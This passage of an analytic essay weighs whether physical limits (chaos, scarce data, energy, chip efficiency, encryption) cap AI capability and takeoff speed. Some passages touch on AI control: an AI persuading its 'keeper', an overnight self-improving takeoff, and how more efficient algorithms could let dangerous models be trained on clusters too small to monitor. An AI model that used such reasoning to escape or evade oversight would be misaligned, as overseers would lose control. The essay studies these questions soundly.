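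Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, it clearly does, because a child can learn a perfect strategy, and even a player who thinks a million times faster cannot beat it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it is not practical, so players can keep getting closer to it. For the real world, he uses a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and his ideal agent AIXI has the highest possible score.

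The existence of a maximum score does not settle whether an agent could be vastly smarter than people. Two agents that score 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.001, yet the first falls short of a perfect score of 1 by ten times as much as the second. Hutter suggests that in a society of near-ideal agents, a tiny difference might decide who survives. He cannot rule out that humans are already close to the maximum, but he doubts it and finds no good argument for it.

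### Why better measurements buy little extra foresight

The best-understood case of weak returns is forecasting chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos puts a low limit on some abilities, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Suppose the initial measurement has an error of e, and the error grows at a rate r. After time t it is

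error = e × exp(rt).

If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size L, it lasts for

t = (1/r) × ln(L/e).

The length of the forecast therefore grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. Measuring k times more precisely extends the forecast by (ln k)/r, however precise the measurements already were.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* reports that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If we know the position to a tenth of a millimetre and can tolerate an error of one centimetre, we can predict about three collisions. Knowing the position to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, extends the forecast to about eleven. Even a precision of 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, the Planck length, would extend it to only about 47, and quantum uncertainty makes such a measurement impossible.

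Weather forecasts work in a similar way. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial error is 1% of the error that makes a forecast useless. To reach that level in ten days, the error must double about every day and a half, so measurements ten times more precise would extend the forecast by five days. A 20-day forecast would need a hundred times the precision, and a 30-day forecast ten thousand times.

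We can use the same assumptions to estimate how much longer forecasts would last with computing power at the physical ceilings. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid. Halving the spacing gives eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so it takes 16 times as much computation. In general, a grid k times finer takes k^4 times as much. With 10^33 times the computing power, the grid could be 180 million times finer. If the error shrank in proportion, forecasts would last about six weeks longer.

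To use that grid fully, the forecaster would also need measurements just as closely spaced. If the spacing started at ten kilometres, the measurements would have to be about 0.06 millimetres apart throughout the atmosphere. A lack of data would therefore stop the improvement long before the forecaster ran out of computing power. The real gain would be even smaller, because small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit of weather prediction at two weeks.

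Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that forecasting gets exponentially harder, which has offset the exponential growth in computing.

### What chaos does and does not prevent

Chaos rules out some predictions but not others. People can predict which months will probably be wettest in a given town next year, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day that year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than people can, but they add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

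They think human brains may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If it makes the whole brain less predictable, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. This is a good objection to the story about the keeper's tone of voice, but a weaker one to ordinary persuasion, since advertisers and fraudsters succeed without knowing exactly what any one person will do.

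*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that if chaotic systems made planning impossible, people could not plan either. To show that machines cannot do much better than people, a sceptic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. The sceptic's argument would also have to be consistent with the progress that people still expect to make.

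An agent can also control some systems it cannot predict. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues that someone who wanted a machine's help would ask it for a plan that works, and that a good plan would not rely on predicting unpredictable things. The commenter adds that a limit on prediction is different from a limit on how far a machine can exceed people.

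This reply's general conclusion is right. Chaos limits how well any agent can do certain tasks, and people may already be near the limit on some of them, such as forecasting the weather a month ahead. But a limit on one task is no evidence of a limit on designing a machine or proving a theorem. Sotala compared AI with research on human expertise and likewise found that prediction has limits but that AI could still improve substantially on people.

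### Missing data and slow experiments

Lack of evidence can limit an agent even when the system it studies is not chaotic. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51% of the time. After n tosses, chance alone moves the share of heads by about 0.5/√n. Reducing this to half a percentage point takes 10,000 tosses, and an agent that has seen only 100 cannot make up for the missing tosses by thinking harder about the ones it has seen.

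An ideally rational agent would need those tosses too. When data are scarce, it may therefore do little better than a competent person. The lack of data, rather than machines' shortfall from the ideal, leaves little room to outperform humans on such tasks.

Experiments also take time that faster thinking cannot shorten. If a project needs a period H of human thought and a period X of experiments, a machine that thinks s times faster finishes in

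H/s + X.

If a project takes a year of thinking and a year of work that faster thinking can't shorten, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would need a year and 53 minutes instead of two years.

Better thinking can also reduce X. A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, and can run some in parallel or replace some with calculations. If the machine in this example needed only a tenth of the experiments, it would finish in about five weeks. The possible reduction varies by field. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years can't be finished sooner, while a test of a new computer program may take seconds.

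### Evidence from mathematics

These bottlenecks matter least in mathematics. A mathematician who has the axioms has all the evidence a proof requires, and a computer can check a fully formal proof. In late 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

They did so on hardware far below every physical limit. The best chips of that year performed about two million times fewer operations per joule than Landauer's principle allows, even without reversible computing. The systems also could not have succeeded by exhaustive search. If each character can be one of 30 symbols, there are about 10^4,431 ways to fill a single page of 3,000 characters, and 10^120 operations would not be enough to try every combination for even the first 82. The systems must have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs, chosen by imperfect rules of thumb.

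These results are strong evidence that a machine can surpass people without being nearly ideal. The AI systems were not logically omniscient and had to search for proofs, as mathematicians do, but they succeeded where experts had failed for decades.

The proofs are weaker evidence that more computation brings proportionally better results, because AI systems have gained from better algorithms, better training and more computing power, and a solved problem does not show how much each contributed. Success in mathematics transfers most readily to work such as programming, where a machine can test its own answers quickly and easily. It is a poorer guide to fields that depend on scarce data or slow experiments.

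## Whether physical limits slow or cap dangerous AI

A machine that surpassed people might need more energy or chips than anyone can supply, even if it stayed far below the physical limits of computation. Several critics have argued that these demands make superhuman AI impossible, or at least far off.

### The claim that energy forbids superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power such a machine would use by multiplying four numbers:

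power = power of one brain × inefficiency of computers relative to brains × number of brains to match × margin of superiority.

Stiefel and Coggan multiply the brain's power use of 12 watts by 2.7 × 10^13, for the computer's inefficiency relative to the brain, and by 8 billion brains, since the machine would compete with humanity as a whole. They then multiply by 3, the margin by which the machine would surpass humanity, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output and more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that only had to beat one person by the same margin would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times US capacity. They conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present kinds of computer, though not impossible in principle.

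The inefficiency figure comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its molecules. Simulating ten million neurons took 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one the same way would take 2.7 gigawatts. Dividing that by the 12 watts a human brain uses gives a ratio of 2.25 × 10^8, although Stiefel and Coggan's paper gives 9 × 10^8. The paper then multiplies by 30,000 to bring the simulation up to real time. Correcting the ratio divides every result by four, which changes little when the totals are this large.

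A more serious problem is that the simulation measures what it takes to reproduce a brain's biology, which may be far more than it takes to do what a brain does. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take a supercomputer, even though a much simpler machine can add two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation. They doubt that leaving out biological detail would be enough, even if it reduced the requirements by a factor of a thousand.

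Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, gives a very different answer. If that is enough, a single H100 has the necessary raw speed at 700 watts, and the inefficiency falls from 27 trillion to about 58. The formula then gives 2,100 watts for a machine three times as capable as one person. Beating all of humanity threefold would take 1.7 × 10^13 watts, nearly as much power as humanity now uses for everything. That is still out of reach, but because of the chip rather than thermodynamics. At Landauer's minimum, the same number of low-precision FLOP would take about 700 kilowatts. A machine also probably would not have to match the sum of all human brains, since most are asleep or busy with something else at any given moment.

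In 2016, Anders Sandberg answered a similar claim by Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who had helped calculate the most computation one observer could ever perform. Krauss had estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, against about 10 watts for the brain, and that closing the gap would take 120 years. He assumed that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every three years, but Sandberg pointed out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that it had been doubling about every 1.57 years. Krauss's figure also implied that the brain performs about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates.

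Sandberg's main objection was that someone who assumes a number of operations for the brain and then works out the energy can get any answer they like. For example, a standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model takes 13 and may behave well enough. Hardware built for a single kind of calculation can save another factor of 10 to 100. How a system carries out a task can matter even more. Sorting a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time.

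Sandberg also gave a much lower estimate of the energy needed. In one simple model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. If the brain's 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, Landauer's minimum for that loss is about 3 × 10^-10 watts, tens of billions of times less than the brain uses. Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail intelligence requires, so energy estimates can support almost any conclusion about AI. Sandberg thought a limit would have to be tighter than this to be reassuring.

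### Dettmers's argument from chips

Tim Dettmers, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher known for making AI models run efficiently, bases his argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) on hardware, starting with the movement of data. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do everything people can.) A chip must move numbers from memory to the circuits that do arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving the numbers. Memory already fills most of a modern chip, and Dettmers says that extra arithmetic circuits would be useless because memory could not keep them supplied.

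He adds that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips become ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs about the same. Once chips stop improving, each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

Dettmers thinks this has already happened. He thinks the performance of graphics chips per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and shorter number formats. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving one or two more years of progress from scaling. In his view, a superintelligence could not avoid these limits by improving itself, because its improvements would run into the same rising costs.

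Dettmers counts a machine as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and part of his essay argues that the data needed to train robots are too expensive. But a machine that could not do such work might still be very good at breaking into computers, so this argument has little bearing on whether AI could be dangerous.

Dan Fu, who leads work on chip software at Together AI, published a reply within a week. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that finished models often run at less than 10%. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because the ones in use were trained on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to be reflected in them.

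Using chips at 100% of their capacity instead of 20% would give five times as much training from the same hardware. That would equal several years of hardware progress, but engineers could do it only once, so it would only delay Dettmers's limit. Shorter number formats offer a gain of similar size. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit makes training 1.9 times as fast and running a model up to three times as fast, but a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1.

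Dirk Bruere objected in a comment on Dettmers's essay that it ignored analogue hardware such as memristors, which store numbers as electrical resistance. Memristors can do arithmetic where the data is stored, which would avoid much of the data movement that worries Dettmers, but this advantage has mostly yet to be demonstrated.

The history of AI progress fits Dettmers's account poorly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines many tests of AI models. The best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, about six years after Dettmers thinks chips peaked. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

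In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had resisted experts for decades, which did not look like a plateau either. Dettmers's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still prove right about scaling. He never denied that AI would be useful, and in January 2026 he wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should produce more than 90% of code and text. He and Fu debated their essays that month in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), and both said that the benefit of agents depends on how people use them.

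Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. This is the strongest evidence against treating chips as a cap. If he is right, AI would keep improving even if chips stopped improving, though more slowly.

### Whether efficiency rules out an overnight takeoff

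Cannell thinks the brain is close to the efficiency limit for conventional hardware, and he draws a narrower conclusion from this. His follow-up essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, disputes the "foom" scenario, in which an AI with the ability of one person improves itself to the ability of a whole civilisation within days or hours. If brains and chips are already near their limits, an AI that redesigned its own hardware would have few orders of magnitude of efficiency left to gain.

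This is a good argument against an overnight jump in hardware, and it holds even if Cannell is wrong about the brain. The best conventional chips may be a few hundred times more efficient than the H100, but a factory needs months to turn a new design into chips.

An AI can get more from computation in two other ways, by using more chips or better software. Doubling the number of chips doubles the computation even if efficiency stays the same, but this too takes time, because somebody has to build the chips and power them. Better software can spread to existing chips in minutes.

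Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. Estimates of its speed differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites earlier research that found the computation needed fell threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the paper objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expects a figure close to the older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds faster progress than earlier studies did, though its estimate is broadly in line with theirs.

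Software would take 6.3 years to become a thousand times more efficient if its efficiency tripled each year, and 1.7 years if it grew 60-fold each year. To make the same progress in a week, research would have to run about 330 times faster in the first case and 90 times faster in the second.

AI tools have so far had a much smaller effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The speedup for engineers who use them is larger, but engineering is only part of the labour, and research also needs computation for experiments. An overnight takeoff would therefore require a sharp break from the progress seen so far. The limits on chip efficiency do not rule it out, however, and they are even weaker evidence against a takeoff that lasts a year or two.

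### Adding up the room that remains

Forethought, a research organisation, has estimated how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for better algorithms, so a method that needs half the operations counts as doubling the hardware. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the methods.

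Forethought first estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. It takes a human brain to perform 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. It guesses that a model called GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each FLOP were as useful in the model as in the brain, the model would learn 10^5 times less efficiently than a person. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains out of cells. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, which makes 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

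The guess of 10^29 now looks too high. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Using 10^26 instead of 10^29 shrinks the gap to human learning from five orders of magnitude to two and lowers the software total to between 6 and 12, with a midpoint of 9. The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime is also uncertain by about two orders of magnitude in either direction. The most speculative part of the total is the room for improvement beyond the brain, which nobody has measured.

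Chip technology adds about 6 orders of magnitude, which is still roughly the distance from the best chips of late 2026 to Landauer's minimum. Conventional chips can cover only about two of those six, and the rest would require a technology that nobody has built.

The third line is power on Earth, with 5 orders of magnitude. When Forethought made its estimate in March 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought assumes that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. The 3,000-fold increase is extreme, because 3,000 times humanity's present energy use is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including the oceans. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's electricity use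 to nearly double by 2050.

Collecting all the light from the Sun would add 9 more orders of magnitude, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. The engineering this would require is entirely hypothetical.

| Source of growth | Forethought's estimate (orders of magnitude) | Main guess | Updated estimate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Software | 12 | How far learning could improve on the brain | 9 |
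| Chip technology | 6 | That chips can approach Landauer's minimum | 6, or 2 for conventional chips |
| Power on Earth | 5 | That solar collectors could cover much of the planet | 5 |
| Total on Earth | 23 | | 20 |
| The rest of the Sun's light | 9 | That anyone could build the collectors | 9 |
| Total with the whole Sun | 32 | | 29 |

If chips stay conventional, the updated total on Earth is 16 orders of magnitude, which still leaves a great deal of room for improvement. An AI that improved only its own software could gain about 9 orders of magnitude without new power stations or factories.

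These totals measure the inputs to AI, and its outputs may grow much more slowly. Forethought also notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does.

### The limits that bind now

The limits AI companies face today are far below any of these ceilings. In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase. If AI used 10% to 20% of data-centre power at the start of that period, as Forethought assumed, its consumption would grow five- to ninefold, which is less than one of the five orders of magnitude that Forethought allowed for power on Earth.

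The IEA attributes the pace to long waits to connect new data centres to the grid and to shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity, not to thermodynamics. In places such as Texas and Denmark, developers have planned far more projects than the grid can support, and some will never go ahead.

Energy only loosely limits AI training, as a single run shows. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s running at 20% of capacity. The run takes 140 million chip-hours and about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly a five-thousandth of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The electricity costs $10 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting the chips at $2 an hour costs $280 million, so a chip shortage would constrain the company long before the price of electricity did. At Landauer's minimum, the same number of low-precision FLOP would take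 less than one kilowatt-hour.

Shortages of chips and power can slow AI. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms. But shortages slow progress less when most of that progress comes from algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60% to 80%.

This weakens one of the main ideas for controlling AI, monitoring the large clusters of chips that powerful models need. A user of the forum LessWrong argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous ones. The concern is reasonable. A run of that size still takes about 16,000 H100s working for a year at 20% of capacity, which would be hard to hide, but each improvement in algorithms lowers the number of chips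 needed.

Since physical limits will not stop AI development any time soon, some AI companies are discussing artificial ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

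### Where a ceiling gives a usable guarantee

Physical limits can protect people when an attacker has to do a known and enormous amount of work. Encryption is the clearest case. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. AES, a widely used cipher, can use a 256-bit key, which has 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible values. An attacker who knows no better method has to try them one by one.

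An ordinary computer that counts through the keys overwrites at least one bit each time. At room temperature, the least energy this takes is

1.2 × 10^77 × 2.9 × 10^-21 = about 3 × 10^56 joules.

That is the lifetime energy output of nearly three trillion Suns. An attacker with all the energy the Sun has yet to radiate could count through only about one key in six trillion. No amount of intelligence helps, because the minimum energy per erasure is the same for every attacker.

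The limit on how fast matter can compute leads to a very different answer. At 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 3.2 × 10^75 operations per second. It could try every key in 36 seconds at one operation per key, or in about six weeks at 100,000 operations per key.

The two answers differ because erasing information uses up energy, while a reversible machine needs energy but doesn't have to use it up. Converting the Earth's whole mass to energy would power 2 × 10^62 erasures at room temperature, which is far too few. Landauer's principle therefore guarantees the key's safety only against machines that erase information as they compute.

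In practice the second attacker is not a threat, because nobody knows how to turn a planet into a computer hotter than the centre of a star. A more modest design would be a reversible computer made of intact atoms, performing 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. If it had the mass of the Earth, it would need about 60,000 years to try every key at one operation per key, and six billion years at 100,000 operations per key.

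Computing at lower temperatures will not help an attacker soon either. At today's sky temperature of 3 kelvins, counting through the keys would still take as much energy as nearly 30 billion Suns emit over their lifetimes. At the temperature of the cosmological horizon, it would take only the energy the Sun emits in a hundredth of a second, but the sky will take 1.4 trillion years to get that cold.

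A quantum computer running Grover's search would need only about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, steps to find a 256-bit key. If each step erased one bit at room temperature, the search would use 10^18 joules. Humanity uses that much energy in about 14 hours, so the energy requirement alone would not protect the key.

Time still prevents a quantum computer from finding the key by brute force, because the steps of Grover's search must run one after another. At a billion steps per second, a single machine would take 10^22 years. Dividing the keys among many machines speeds up the search only by the square root of the number of machines, so finishing within a century would take about 10^40 of them. If each weighed a kilogram, together they would weigh as much as six billion Suns.

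Thermodynamics gives a 128-bit key little protection, because the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to count through all the possible keys is only about 10^18 joules. Real chips would need millions of times more, but that reflects their engineering rather than a physical limit. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user. With a 512-bit key, even the 10^120 operations of the observable universe would cover only a negligible share of the possibilities.

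All of this assumes that the attacker has to search for the key. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, and a shortcut would make the energy calculation irrelevant. Finding one is a mathematical problem, and AI systems have become good at solving such problems.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had noticed. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovered a key from HAWK-256, a small test version, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. Breaking HAWK-256 was supposed to require about 2^64 steps, which would have taken the same server about six years at a billion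 steps per second on each core.

The cryptographer JP Aumasson considers the attack on HAWK a meaningful break, though not a practical one against larger versions. He reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that it lowers the security of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to 81. A loss of 20 bits reduces the computation needed for an attack by a factor of about a million, without any improvement in hardware. Constantin reports in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) that each discovery cost about $100,000 and that the work on HAWK took 60 hours.

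The other attack concerns AES with a 128-bit key, which scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack works on a version with only seven. It removes a guessing step from an older method, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of less than ten bits. According to SC Media, it still requires an impractical amount of chosen data, and the full cipher is unaffected. Aumasson suggests that the failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. That failure is some evidence that AES has no easy shortcut, though a better model might find one. In December, Fike (2026), in *Anthropic Used Claude to Discover a New Cryptographic Attack Method*, reported that Claude had helped Anthropic's researchers find a new way to attack encryption.

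Many systems fail for reasons unrelated to the hard mathematical problem they rely on. For *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) set AI agents to look for weaknesses in published cryptographic designs, then reviewed what they found. Eight designs did not do what their inventors had claimed. In one, a commitment, which is meant to fix a hidden message in advance, could be opened to show any message. In another, an electronic voting system did not stop voters from proving how they had voted. Each flaw was in what had been built on the mathematical assumption, so the system could be unsafe even if the assumption was true.

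Software adds more weak points. Anthropic reports that the same model had earlier found mistakes in how several major cryptographic libraries implemented sound algorithms. An attacker can also steal a key from a computer's memory or trick its owner into handing it over, and both take far fewer than 2^256 operations.
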